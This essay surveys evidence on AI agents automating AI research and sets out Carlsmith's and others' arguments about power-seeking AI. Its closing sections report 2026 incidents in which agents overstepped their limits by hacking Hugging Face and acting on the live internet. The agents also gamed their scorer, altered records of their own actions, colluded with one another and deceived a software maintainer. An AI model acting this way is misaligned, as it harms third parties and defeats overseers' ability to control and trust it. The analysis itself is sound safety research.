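Until June 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for less total time than its staff worked. By mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that a person worked. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. An agent may spend hours on something a person would have seen was hopeless, or finish in minutes what would have taken a person all day.

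OpenAI also used an AI classifier to estimate how often agents succeed at what researchers ask of them. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. So if agents succeeded at 70 percent of tasks of that length, they would have completed less than 35 percent without intervention. The estimates leave out tasks whose outcome was unclear, which may well include much of the open-ended research.

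An intervention can take little time. A researcher who spends half an hour steering an agent through a task that would usually take six hours still gets the result with a twelfth of the effort. Such interventions limit autonomy more than usefulness, although someone has to be available when the agent needs help. If a researcher runs several agents at once, the researcher's attention could limit how much work gets done.

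OpenAI sorted its agents' output into Epoch AI's six groups of tasks. Output grew in every group between January and August, particularly in technical help and monitoring experiments, but high-level planning remained a minimal share. This fits OpenAI's statement that people set the priorities, but it is weak evidence on its own because the company measured output in tokens, which are small pieces of text. An agent may write thousands of lines of code to carry out a decision stated in one sentence.

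Some of the clearest changes at OpenAI were in how researchers got help from one another. Several teams had held office hours for colleagues whose experiments were failing. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts to one of the main internal channels for technical support also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where people asked those questions instead. The company does not present these changes as measurements of research progress, but they are harder to dismiss than a count of lines of code because people had little reason to change their habits to improve a published figure.

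Researchers also ran more experiments per person than at any time since OpenAI began tracking this in January 2025. The company's computing power grew substantially over the same period, so agents may account for only part of the increase. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than these figures, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time.

### An outside review of Anthropic

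Companies select what they publish about themselves. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Even sincere reports can mislead. In May 2026 METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a survey of how staff used the models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing, and its own earlier research had found that people's answers to such questions are poorly calibrated.

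On 5 November 2026, METR published two reports on Anthropic, one of which drew on about 11 weeks of access to internal data and on interviews with employees. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's main estimate, that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The models had gained as much on benchmarks in one year as in the two years from October 2023 to October 2025. METR ruled out growth in training compute as the cause, and its researchers guessed that Anthropic's use of AI caused much of the speedup.

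This is the best evidence so far of a feedback loop in AI research, because the reviewers came from outside and could see scores for unreleased models. It also suggests that such a loop can speed up research while people still choose the problems. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who wrote that METR had concluded AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but thought it hard to say by how much.

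METR cautioned that the acceleration it estimated might apply only to tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and not to messier ones. It also cautioned that Anthropic might have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent gains look larger. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, gives METR's uncertainty range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. At the lower end, the change would be noticeable but not dramatic.

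Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, finds the report alarming. He writes that a naive extrapolation would put full recursive self-improvement (the "RSI" in his title) less than a year away, and he emphasises that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But he notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might help other companies go faster. Both reasons are understandable, but outsiders cannot check the finding that matters most to the forecast. According to Mowshowitz, METR's staff had not expected a large acceleration, so at least they were not reporting what they had hoped to find.

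Anthropic also plans to place outside evaluators from several organisations inside the company, with access comparable to employees', Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. If those evaluators rated a sample of tasks on the same scale, without seeing Claude's ratings, the public would have a check on the 26 percent figure as well.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

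AI laboratories are unusual workplaces, and their staff know the models better than almost anyone. The company that He and colleagues studied sells customer-support software to businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told several hundred engineers to double their productivity within twelve months, measured as merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company paid for AI coding tools and put no limit on their use.

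He and colleagues had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer's monthly pull requests more than doubled, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90 percent of all pull requests as written by AI.

Some of this increase might have happened without AI, so the researchers compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI, and subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use did not change in those months. Their main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output to 1.46 times its earlier level. Only about 12 percent came at once. The rest came as developers used the tools more, and the increase reached a doubling after roughly nine months, which is still very fast compared with the spread of electricity.

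The direction of this effect is more certain than its size. Developers decided for themselves when to start using the tools and how much to use them, and productive people may use them more. Two other statistical methods, which compare each developer only with colleagues who had not yet started, put the increase at 14 and 18 percent, though the 18 percent figure could be due to chance. He and colleagues think these methods attribute too much of the increase to the general trend and too little to AI.

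The company had also announced how it would measure success, which gave developers a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. They don't appear to have done so, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Extra days of work account for at most a fifth of the increase. New features and bug fixes rose faster than routine maintenance. These results don't establish that customers got more out of the software, and He and colleagues don't claim that they do.

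The growth in output was much larger than the growth in people to check it:

| Measure | Early 2025 or before the rise | April 2026 or the latest level |
|---|---|---|
| Total pull requests, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| Developers reviewing, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests that an AI program reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
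| Pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |

These figures imply that people commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, but that the number they left without a comment roughly quadrupled. The median reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, but approved about twice as many changes without commenting. The company also began to let some AI-reviewed changes through automatically.

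When the limiting step shifted from writing code to checking it, the company asked for less human checking. A shortage of reviewers had led people to hand over judgment before anyone had established that the machine was as good at it.

He and colleagues looked for signs that quality had suffered. The share of changes that developers later had to undo fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature after merging AI-written code. Quality therefore did not collapse suddenly, but these measures would miss faults that nobody had noticed yet and code that works today but will be difficult to change next year. The share of changes that developers merged is even less informative, because automated or lenient reviewers had altered the standard for accepting them.

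AI-written changes also took about 20 percent longer to go from the first human review to merging than other changes by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. The adjustment may not capture everything that makes AI-written code harder to review, but the delay is what one would expect if code had become easier to write while reviewers' time remained scarce. The company's spending on one of the tools, Claude Code, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. Spending per pull request rose more than tenfold, not counting the time of the people involved.

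Within the company, adopting AI was associated with a 44 percent rise in coding in codebases begun since 2022. The rise in older codebases was only 12 percent, which could be chance. The newer codebases also use more modern programming languages, so age may not explain the difference. Managers, who had written little code before, had the largest increase of any group, about 86 percent. Their main job was deciding what others should build, and they could now build some of it themselves instead of waiting for someone else to do it.

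The records cannot show whether better models produced a sudden jump in output. Many programmers regarded Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, as a large advance. A study of one company tested for a rise in output after each of three model releases, and after an invented release date in August 2025, when no new model came out. The invented date had as large an apparent effect as the real ones. Output was rising so steadily across the whole company that the test could not have distinguished a jump at any single release from the general trend.

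He and his colleagues regard their results as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average, since few companies are as enthusiastic about AI or spend as generously on it. The study still supports a modest version of the usefulness argument. Faster implementation made human judgment the bottleneck, as it had in the 100-hour project.

### More code but not many more users

A merged pull request is only a step towards software that people use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang tracked releases and downloads, in work that MIT Sloan described in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). They found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but releases of finished software by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise to match.

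Amdahl's law could simply explain the gap between activity and releases. Suppose developers write code 2.8 times as fast, which is what a 180 percent increase would mean if activity measured speed, and everything else takes as long as before. Releases would then come 1.3 times as fast if writing code had originally taken about 36 percent of the time. The other 64 percent would go to deciding what to build, reviewing and testing it, and preparing it for users. That division of work is believable, so the gap could arise without any loss of quality.

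But the figures would look the same if much of the extra code were not worth having. An AI tool may write long solutions where a person would write short ones, or produce several versions that the developer throws away. Developers may also put more into each release, so the number of releases would understate what they achieved. To decide between these explanations, researchers would need to know what the extra code does.

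Downloads are even harder to interpret. Users have limited time, and most already have software that is good enough. If every developer of note-taking programs doubled the number of features, downloads would probably not double, but users might be better off even if downloads stayed the same. Downloads may also come months or years after a release.

Developers may already have been working on their best ideas, and AI let them add ones that fewer people wanted. If developers run short of good ideas, as the group with three research projects could, a tool that only writes code faster will add less and less. A system that noticed what users needed but had not asked for could raise downloads, but so could better advertising. We can't tell from the figures from Demirer and colleagues whether developers lacked good ideas or users' attention.

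### Mathematics, a software port and an enzyme

Reports on single projects give more detail about who did what, but people usually hear about a project because it succeeded. If 200 teams gave an AI system a hard problem and ten solved it and announced the result, a reader would see ten successes and none of the 190 failures. The successes would prove that such work was possible but give almost no evidence of how often such attempts succeed. Kirgis and colleagues avoided this difficulty by choosing their two research questions before they knew how the agents would do.

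In July 2026 Jarred Sumner described the port of Bun to the programming language Rust. Bun, which he created, runs JavaScript code. A port is a large job, but it is unusually well structured in Herbert Simon's sense, because the old program already defines what the new one should do and anyone can run both on the same input and compare the results. A person has to decide that the port is worth doing, but after that an AI system can check much of its own work. Success at a port is therefore good evidence that an AI system can sustain a long implementation, but much weaker evidence that it can design a new program whose users don't yet know what they want.

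Open problems in mathematics also have a clear question, though nobody knows the answer. In September 2026 Epoch AI ran AI systems on open problems posed by Erdős, as part of its FrontierMath project. People had again chosen the problems. Mathematicians had also sorted them over decades, since a question that proved trivial or badly stated would usually have dropped off the list.

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many of them with formal proofs in Lean. *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, 2026) mentions a result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function and a proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture. OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof could contain errors.

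Even when a result has a proof in Lean, people have to decide whether it matters. At a week per manuscript, one mathematician would take about 14 years to read them all. Even quickly judging which to read first would be a lot of work.

What the release shows about problem selection depends on where the questions came from. If mathematicians supplied a list of 722 questions, the model did a very large amount of implementation. If the model found the questions and other mathematicians later took them up, it also succeeded at choosing problems, which the agents in *IdeaTaste* did badly. The number of manuscripts doesn't distinguish between these cases. A fair assessment also requires knowing how many questions the model attempted, because 722 successes out of 1,000 would be a far higher success rate than 722 out of 100,000.

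A public dispute over an enzyme system centred on where the question had come from. In September 2026 Reuters reported Anthropic's announcement in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. Soon afterwards The New York Times ran the headline *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* A group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

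Both accounts could be true, since "helped discover" covers anything from suggesting the whole idea to analysing data that someone else had recognised as important. But they imply very different things about the three jobs. If Claude picked out the system from a mass of biological data, it did the part that Hassabis considers hardest. If the Copenhagen group's findings pointed Claude to the system, people had chosen the problem, and Claude's share was closer to implementation. Dated records of what the scientists gave Claude, and of what Claude proposed before it saw their findings, would do much to settle the question.

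## Why the same abilities appear in arguments about catastrophe

A person who chooses a problem, checks a result or carries out a plan has a chance to notice that something is wrong. An AI system that took over all three jobs would save people time but remove those chances. Many arguments about AI and catastrophe therefore start from the same abilities as arguments about its usefulness.

### From usefulness to risk

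The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote one of the most careful versions while at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, asks whether AI systems could permanently take power from nearly all of humanity by 2070. He is concerned with systems that have three properties:

- Advanced capability: they outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion.
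- Agentic planning: they make plans and carry them out to achieve objectives, using a model of the world.
- Strategic awareness: their model of the world is good enough to predict what would follow if they gained or lost power over people.

AlphaGo plans its moves, but it has no strategic awareness because it models only the Go board. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request isn't planning in Carlsmith's sense unless it writes the plan to bring about some outcome.

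Carlsmith's argument has six premises. In outline, it runs as follows:

1. Planning and strategic awareness are useful for many things people want done, such as selling a product, running an experiment or winning an election.
2. Companies and governments therefore have strong incentives to build systems with these properties.
3. It is much harder to give such a system the right objectives than to build one that merely behaves well enough in testing for people to want to use it.
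4. A system with flawed objectives will often find that power helps to achieve them. It may then choose intermediate goals such as acquiring money or computers, or preventing people from switching it off.
5. If people failed to correct enough of these systems, humanity could lose control of its future for good.

In 2021 Carlsmith put the probability of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5 percent, and a year later he raised it to more than 10 percent. His original estimate included a 65 percent chance that such systems would be feasible by 2070, which implies about an 8 percent chance of catastrophe if they are. He calls these figures subjective and unstable.

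The first two steps depend on something close to the usefulness argument. Carlsmith thinks planning is most valuable in complex, unfamiliar situations with little room for trial and error, much like Ngo's example of running a company. He writes that it would be "a substantial source of comfort" if other kinds of system could do the same work just as well. He also warns that people have a poor record of predicting which human abilities a machine will need. For example, the self-driving cars of 2021 had little broad understanding of what was going on around them, though driving might seem to require it.

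Dividing the work among several programs might not remove the risk. Carlsmith imagines automating a chief executive's job with one program that generates plans, one that predicts their effect on earnings, one that predicts whether a panel of people would find them legal and ethical, and one that splits them into tasks. No single program has the goal of running the company, but together they plan strategically. The absence of a general agent may therefore not be enough to make Drexler's collection of services safe. People could do some of the subtasks as a safeguard, but Carlsmith expects pressure to replace them as the programs get faster.

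### Why a planner might seek power

Carlsmith imagines an AI system that runs an electrical grid. Its designers want it to supply two towns, but a flaw in its objectives makes it cut off one of them in certain storms. People could be badly hurt, but the damage would stay within the grid. The system would be far more dangerous if it broke into other computers to improve its calculations, or stopped its operators from taking back control.

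Carlsmith expects a system with planning, strategic awareness and flawed objectives to seek power by default, because power helps with almost any objective. Researchers call this idea instrumental convergence. The system does not have to dislike people or value power for its own sake.

An early example came from an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of simulated agents played hide-and-seek. OpenAI rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for finding them, but the agents learned to take control of blocks and ramps and lock them in place because this helped them win. Carlsmith notes that the environment was very simple and that nobody was trying to discourage this behaviour, whereas developers of a real product presumably would.

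One objection is that many people plan well without seeking much power. Carlsmith replies that this depends on how much they would have to give up to get it. Few people devote their lives to building a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. By this reasoning, good behaviour from a system that could gain little by misbehaving is weak evidence of how a system that could gain a lot would behave.

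Carlsmith takes more seriously the possibility that training might teach systems never to consider seizing power, even if their objectives remain flawed in other ways. Such a system would understand how power could help it but consistently disregard this. He suspects such training would be hard to achieve, but he also names instrumental convergence as one of the points where his argument is most likely to be wrong. The question is partly empirical, and incidents in 2026 provided some evidence.

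### What people can catch while doing the three jobs

Power-seeking is not the only danger in handing over the three jobs. Suppose a hospital asks an AI system to shorten its waiting times:

- In selecting the problem, the system might decide to reduce the number of names on the waiting list, although the hospital wanted patients treated sooner.
- In judging solutions, it might accept a plan to remove everyone who has missed an appointment, which the doctors would reject.
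- In implementing the plan, it might send thousands of letters overnight, before anyone could object.

A person doing any of the three jobs could have prevented this. Suppose 1,000 proposed projects would each do serious harm, and a person doing any one of the jobs has an 80 percent chance of noticing the harm and stopping the project. The speeds below come from the 100-hour project used earlier to illustrate Amdahl's law.

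| Jobs the machine has taken over | Speed compared with the start | Harmful projects that go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 8 |
| Implementing | 3.3 times | 40 |
| Implementing and checking | 9.2 times | 200 |
| All three | 100 times | 1,000 |

Replacing the last person produces the largest increases in both speed and harm. The last column assumes that the machine never catches a harmful project. If it caught as many as the person it replaced, the number would stay at 8, and a machine that caught more could lower it. The safety of full automation therefore depends on how well the machine judges harm and whether its objectives lead it to act on that judgment. Three people, like automatic checkers, would help less than the table suggests if they tended to miss the same faults.

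### Where autonomy, generality and capability meet

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues that the danger is greatest in systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence (his term for capability). He defines full AGI as a system with all three at or above the level of the best people. Such a system could replace people entirely, and he thinks nobody could reliably control versions far above human level. He wants governments to prevent the development of full AGI through limits on computing power and strict legal liability, at least until developers can show that it is safe.

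In the chapter *Engineering the future*, Aguirre proposes building what he calls "Tool AI" instead. The least worrying systems have only one of the three properties. Systems with two, such as a highly capable one that answers questions on any subject but takes no action, are more useful and riskier. He compares some tools to a chainsaw and does not claim that a tool is automatically safe.

Aguirre believes people would lose "surprisingly little" by stopping short of AGI. He argues that powerful tools would help existing biologists and physicists make much faster progress. He admits that some cures would arrive later and that this would be a real loss. But people could still build AGI later if it proved safe and enjoy most of its benefits, whereas they might never recover from building it too early.

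Aguirre and supporters of the usefulness argument can agree on which abilities are dangerous and still disagree about how much benefit those abilities bring. At the speeds in the table, research that would take people 50 years would take about five and a half years if people still chose the problems, and six months if they did not. Having people choose the problems would therefore still save most of the time, but five and a half years would be too long for a patient who needed a resulting treatment within two. If important work turned out to need a general system making its own decisions throughout, Aguirre's proposal would give up much more of the benefit.

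Aguirre also suggests combining several limited programs into a system that is general and capable as a whole but remains under human control. Limiting each program is not enough, because the combination could still act as an agent, as Carlsmith's example of an automated chief executive shows. Aguirre therefore argues that people should make the important decisions and that developers should guarantee limits on whatever the system does by itself. By a guarantee he means a stated probability of failure with good reasons to believe it, as engineers provide in other safety-critical fields. He hopes mathematical proofs about software could supply some of these reasons, but so far such proofs work only for short programs and simple properties.

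### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that AI could become so capable that people can no longer control it. In AI Snake Oil they define capability as the ability to solve specified tasks correctly, and power as the ability to change the world. They see capability as a property of the system and argue that people decide how much power to give it.

Narayanan and Kapoor use as their example a description of "powerful AI" by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. It begins with abilities, such as proving unsolved theorems and writing good novels, and goes on to actions that someone would have to permit, such as ordering materials and directing experiments. Narayanan and Kapoor say that people can refuse permission however capable a system becomes. They expect businesses to have strong reasons not to use AI without adequate oversight, as with self-driving cars, and they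 want regulation where those reasons are too weak.

Carlsmith explained four years earlier why such incentives might fail. He agrees that companies will not knowingly release a system that is obviously useless or out of control. He worries more about one that passes its tests, does extremely valuable work and misbehaves only in situations the tests did not cover. To illustrate the temptation to use such a system, he imagines chimpanzees engineered to be cleverer than people. They can design vaccines and win elections if suitably rewarded, but would take power if they saw a good opportunity. During a pandemic, some governments would surely use them, and anyone who refused might fall behind a rival who used them.

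A company also may not have to pay all the costs of a disaster it causes. Suppose it expects to earn $1 billion by releasing a system, with a 1 percent chance of an accident that would cost the company $20 billion and everyone else $500 billion. The company's expected loss is $0.2 billion, so the release looks profitable, but everyone else's expected loss is $5 billion. Strict liability, which Aguirre favours, would make the company responsible for both losses. But few companies could pay $520 billion, and one that expected to go bankrupt anyway might ignore most of that sum.

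The risk also depends on the number of developers. If each of 20 developers independently had a 5 percent chance of releasing a dangerous system, the chance that at least one would do so would be 64 percent. Even if most developers were careful, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, another could still release one.

Carlsmith doesn't think competition always produces recklessness. Drug companies gain a great deal from being first, but regulation, lawsuits and customers' demands have kept their safety standards fairly high. Whether AI companies will behave similarly depends on details that a general argument can't settle. The software company that let some AI-reviewed changes through when it ran short of human reviewers is an example of an ordinary business giving up a check to save time. But its mistakes would be much easier to reverse than the loss of control Carlsmith has in mind.

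A more basic difficulty for Narayanan and Kapoor is that a system might gain power nobody meant to give it. People design the environment a system works in, but they can overlook a way out of it, and a more capable system is more likely to find one. A system's power therefore becomes harder to control as its capability grows, even though power and capability are different.

### Danger from narrow systems

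A program can also contribute to a catastrophe without being general or autonomous. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* gives biology as the clearest case. An expert who wanted to create a new biological weapon would need only a model that was powerful in biology, not AGI. The article predicts that the first society-wide risks will come from systems that far exceed people in one dangerous field and are mediocre in others. It concedes that loss of control over AI does depend on AGI.

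An expert using a narrow biological model to cause harm would still have to choose the goal, judge the model's suggestions and carry out the laboratory work. The skill and time this takes would limit the danger, just as they limit the usefulness of AlphaFold. But a catastrophe might require only one success, so a model that helped a few skilled people could lead to enormous harm even if no general system could replace them.

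A general system could make people who lack those skills dangerous too. Aguirre points out that someone who wants a chemical weapon today would have to find a team of chemists, pay them and persuade them to do something plainly wrong. A highly capable and obedient AI system could remove all three obstacles. Developers would need to restrict who can use such a system and what it will help with. Narrow systems would need the same precautions, so a policy aimed only at AGI would miss part of the problem.

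### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what happened, based on about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning.

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but around 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. They set out to trick the program that scored their work, and appear to have carried out the attack mainly to learn how that program worked. METR found that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their assignment.

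The agents took several of the intermediate steps Carlsmith describes. They gained unauthorized access, gathered information and divided the work, with one agent assigning hundreds of tasks to others. At least a fifth of the agents METR studied showed a clear interest in altering the records of their own actions, and about 7 percent of the records contained small alterations. In the cases METR saw, the intended target of the deception was the automatic scorer, not people.

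The agents organised and carried out a complicated project very effectively, but they also chose the wrong problem. Within hours, they had worked out how to get the answers the test asked for. They continued for days because they believed the scorer would check how they had obtained those answers. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never included such a check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

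Some agents risked failing their tasks to gather information for the group, so concern for their own scores does not explain everything they did. METR attributes the agents' participation partly to a general inclination to help their "peers" and partly to a belief that the group's research into cheating would be useful. When the attack began, almost all the agents already established on the message board took part. A version of the report on the forum LessWrong describes one that refused after concluding that the activity was malicious, but recognising that an action was wrong rarely led an agent to refuse.

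OpenAI's highly persistent internal model did most of this. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that contributed a researcher to the investigation, attributes only about 5 percent of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol in its summary (2026). The investigators could not run the internal model, and they relied heavily on AI to search the enormous records. OpenAI also limited what they could investigate, excluding how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse under other conditions.

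### Tests at the AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found similar behaviour later that month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of hacking tests with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert harmful code into a public software project. It invented people to support its proposal and pressed a real maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

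| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

These figures can't support a reliable ranking of the models. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort, and some agents used accounts and material an earlier agent had left behind, so the runs were not independent. AISI also allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It did not tell the agents to avoid deceiving people, and in some runs an error made the task seem impossible within the rules. Still, some agents behaved this way even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended.

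AISI concludes that the agents acted to complete their assigned task. The security expert Bruce Schneier calls such conduct "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026). A genie in a folk tale may grant a wish in a way the wisher would never have accepted. The label fits the hazard of poor judgment because the agents pursued the assigned result by means that AISI would have rejected.

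AISI could not establish when the agents knew they were dealing with real people, or how far they believed they were in a fictional test. Those beliefs affect how worrying the behaviour is. A system that behaves badly because it thinks nothing is real might improve if people corrected that belief, but one that behaves well only because it suspects a test would be much harder to detect. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists awareness of being in training or in real use among the preconditions of Carlsmith's argument.

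If a company found such behaviour in its own tests, it could hold the model back, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But holding a model back can't prevent harm it causes during testing, and an internal model carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. AISI likewise warns that harm may come from agents in internal research settings, as well as from people who misuse public models.

### Choosing steps and choosing final goals

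People set the tasks in all these cases. The agents at OpenAI and AISI chose their own questions and methods, including ones nobody had authorised, but there is no good evidence that they chose their own final goals. The desire to help other agents comes closest to an exception, but it could be a habit from training, and the help mostly served the shared aim of passing the tests.

Carlsmith's argument requires only that systems pursue an objective, even one people gave them, in ways people did not intend, and that some of those ways involve gaining power. The 2026 incidents are evidence that current agents can do this, at least on a small scale. They are weaker evidence about other kinds of work, because an agent in a hacking test has been told to break into computers, and breaking into another one is an obvious next step. An agent that tried to gain unauthorised access while planning hospital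 appointments would be a more surprising example.

One of the investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the Hugging Face attack was a major warning shot and might be the last. A commenter offered a simpler explanation, that the agents were trying very hard to complete their tasks and found communication and concealment useful. Carlsmith would not find that explanation reassuring, since it is very close to what he means by instrumental convergence. He also expects more capable systems to get better at predicting which actions people will detect and punish. Fewer visible incidents could therefore mean either that developers had solved the problem or that their systems had become better at avoiding notice.

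Researchers could investigate why agents seek access by changing the task and seeing whether they still do it. If agents stopped seeking access once it no longer helped with their assignment, they had probably sought it to complete the assignment. If they kept seeking it across unrelated assignments, even when this lowered their scores, they might have acquired a goal that nobody gave them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and examine their training data, which would make such experiments possible.
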